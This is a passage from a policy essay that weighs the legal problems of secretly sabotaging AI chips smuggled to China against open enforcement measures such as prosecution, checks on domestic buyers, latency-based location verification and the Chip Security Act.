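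The president must also tell the intelligence committees of Congress, or in extraordinary cases eight congressional leaders. William Casey kept the 1982 programme from Congress, and a CIA director who tried that today would need a president willing to strain the law. Traditional counterintelligence and law enforcement are exempt. The FBI might argue that the exemption covers an operation like Intering, because catching spies was one of its aims. That argument would be harder to make for a plan meant mainly to slow down Chinese AI.

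### International law

International law forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice explained that a forbidden intervention must concern something a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic or foreign policy, and must use coercion.

China is clearly entitled to decide its own AI policy, but it is much less clear that a doctored chip coerces anyone, since it comes with no demand and the victim isn't supposed to know about it. China could answer that deliberately breaking a country's computers takes away its ability to choose. It could also argue that the sabotage violates its sovereignty. In the same case, the court found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not break the rule, so refusing to sell China chips is easier to defend than selling it broken ones. The court may never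 hear the question, because neither the United States nor China accepts its compulsory jurisdiction.

Lin (2024), in *Reflections on the Lebanon Pager Attack*, described the explosions as more a supply-chain attack than a cyberattack. Much of the legal argument over the pager attack concerned a different rule, from a 1996 treaty protocol on mines and booby-traps. The protocol bans booby-traps and similar devices in the form of "apparently harmless portable objects" that are specifically designed and built to contain explosives. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, cited this ban at the Security Council soon after the attack.

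Israel's defenders can argue that the ban is meant for things like exploding toys, not working equipment that a state adapts for use against fighters. This argument has some support. When the United States ratified the protocol, it recorded its understanding that states may still adapt other objects as booby-traps, even in advance. But the Mossad made the pagers itself with the explosives already inside, which looks more like building a trap than adapting a pager.

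This ban doesn't cover a GPU that merely fails, because it contains no explosive and nobody designed it to hurt people. If a saboteur made a GPU catch fire, the argument over the pagers would become relevant.

### Enforcement as the alternative

The United States already prosecutes smugglers. The Department of Justice says it seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash in Operation Gatekeeper. Prosecutors charged one defendant with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which allows sentences of up to 20 years, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). In June 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* found that China's long history of smuggling American technology had rarely led to penalties. Prosecutors have since brought much larger cases, but they can't easily reach people who stay in China, and chips are still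 flowing, according to Fortune (2026).

Stricter checks on buyers would act earlier. An opinion article in CyberScoop calls on Congress to pass stronger due diligence laws, because export law is designed to stop goods leaving the country and doesn't block Chinese firms from buying them inside it. Alan Hao Hsu used this gap when he told Lenovo that his customer was American. Sellers already break the law if they sell a chip knowing that it is bound for China, but a general duty to investigate domestic buyers is still a proposal, and it would depend on sellers spotting a well-prepared lie.

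Location verification would keep checking where a chip is after its sale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which a chip uses cryptography to prove its identity and a server times its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there, so it could not pass as a chip in Singapore.

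According to Kellerman, one start-up located an Nvidia H100 to within 500 kilometres using ordinary commercial services. An owner could hide the chip's location by disconnecting it from the internet, but inspectors would then know that it was missing.

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says they might do so through inspections, company declarations or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

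The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already spoken of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three of them, including the Chip Security Act, but Congress still had to vote. Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would probably increase demand for smuggled ones.

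| Measure | Legal position in early December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution and seizure | In force | Seldom reaches buyers in China |
| Stricter checks on domestic buyers | Proposed | Front companies can lie |
| Location verification | In a bill awaiting a vote | Shows that a chip has gone but doesn't bring it back |
| Doctored chips | Would probably need a presidential finding | Exposure would damage trust in lawful sales |

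Open measures also cause friction. In July, Beijing denounced the chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). But the United States can defend open measures in public, and companies can read the rules before they buy.

Sabotaging chips would also undermine location verification, which works only if buyers around the world accept chips that report where they are. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* offers them the reassurance that the bill must not be read as requiring backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Hendrycks, one of the best-known advocates of sabotage as a deterrent, directs the center, so he also has an interest in customers believing that promise. They would have much less reason to believe it if someone found a flaw that the United States had planted in a smuggled server.
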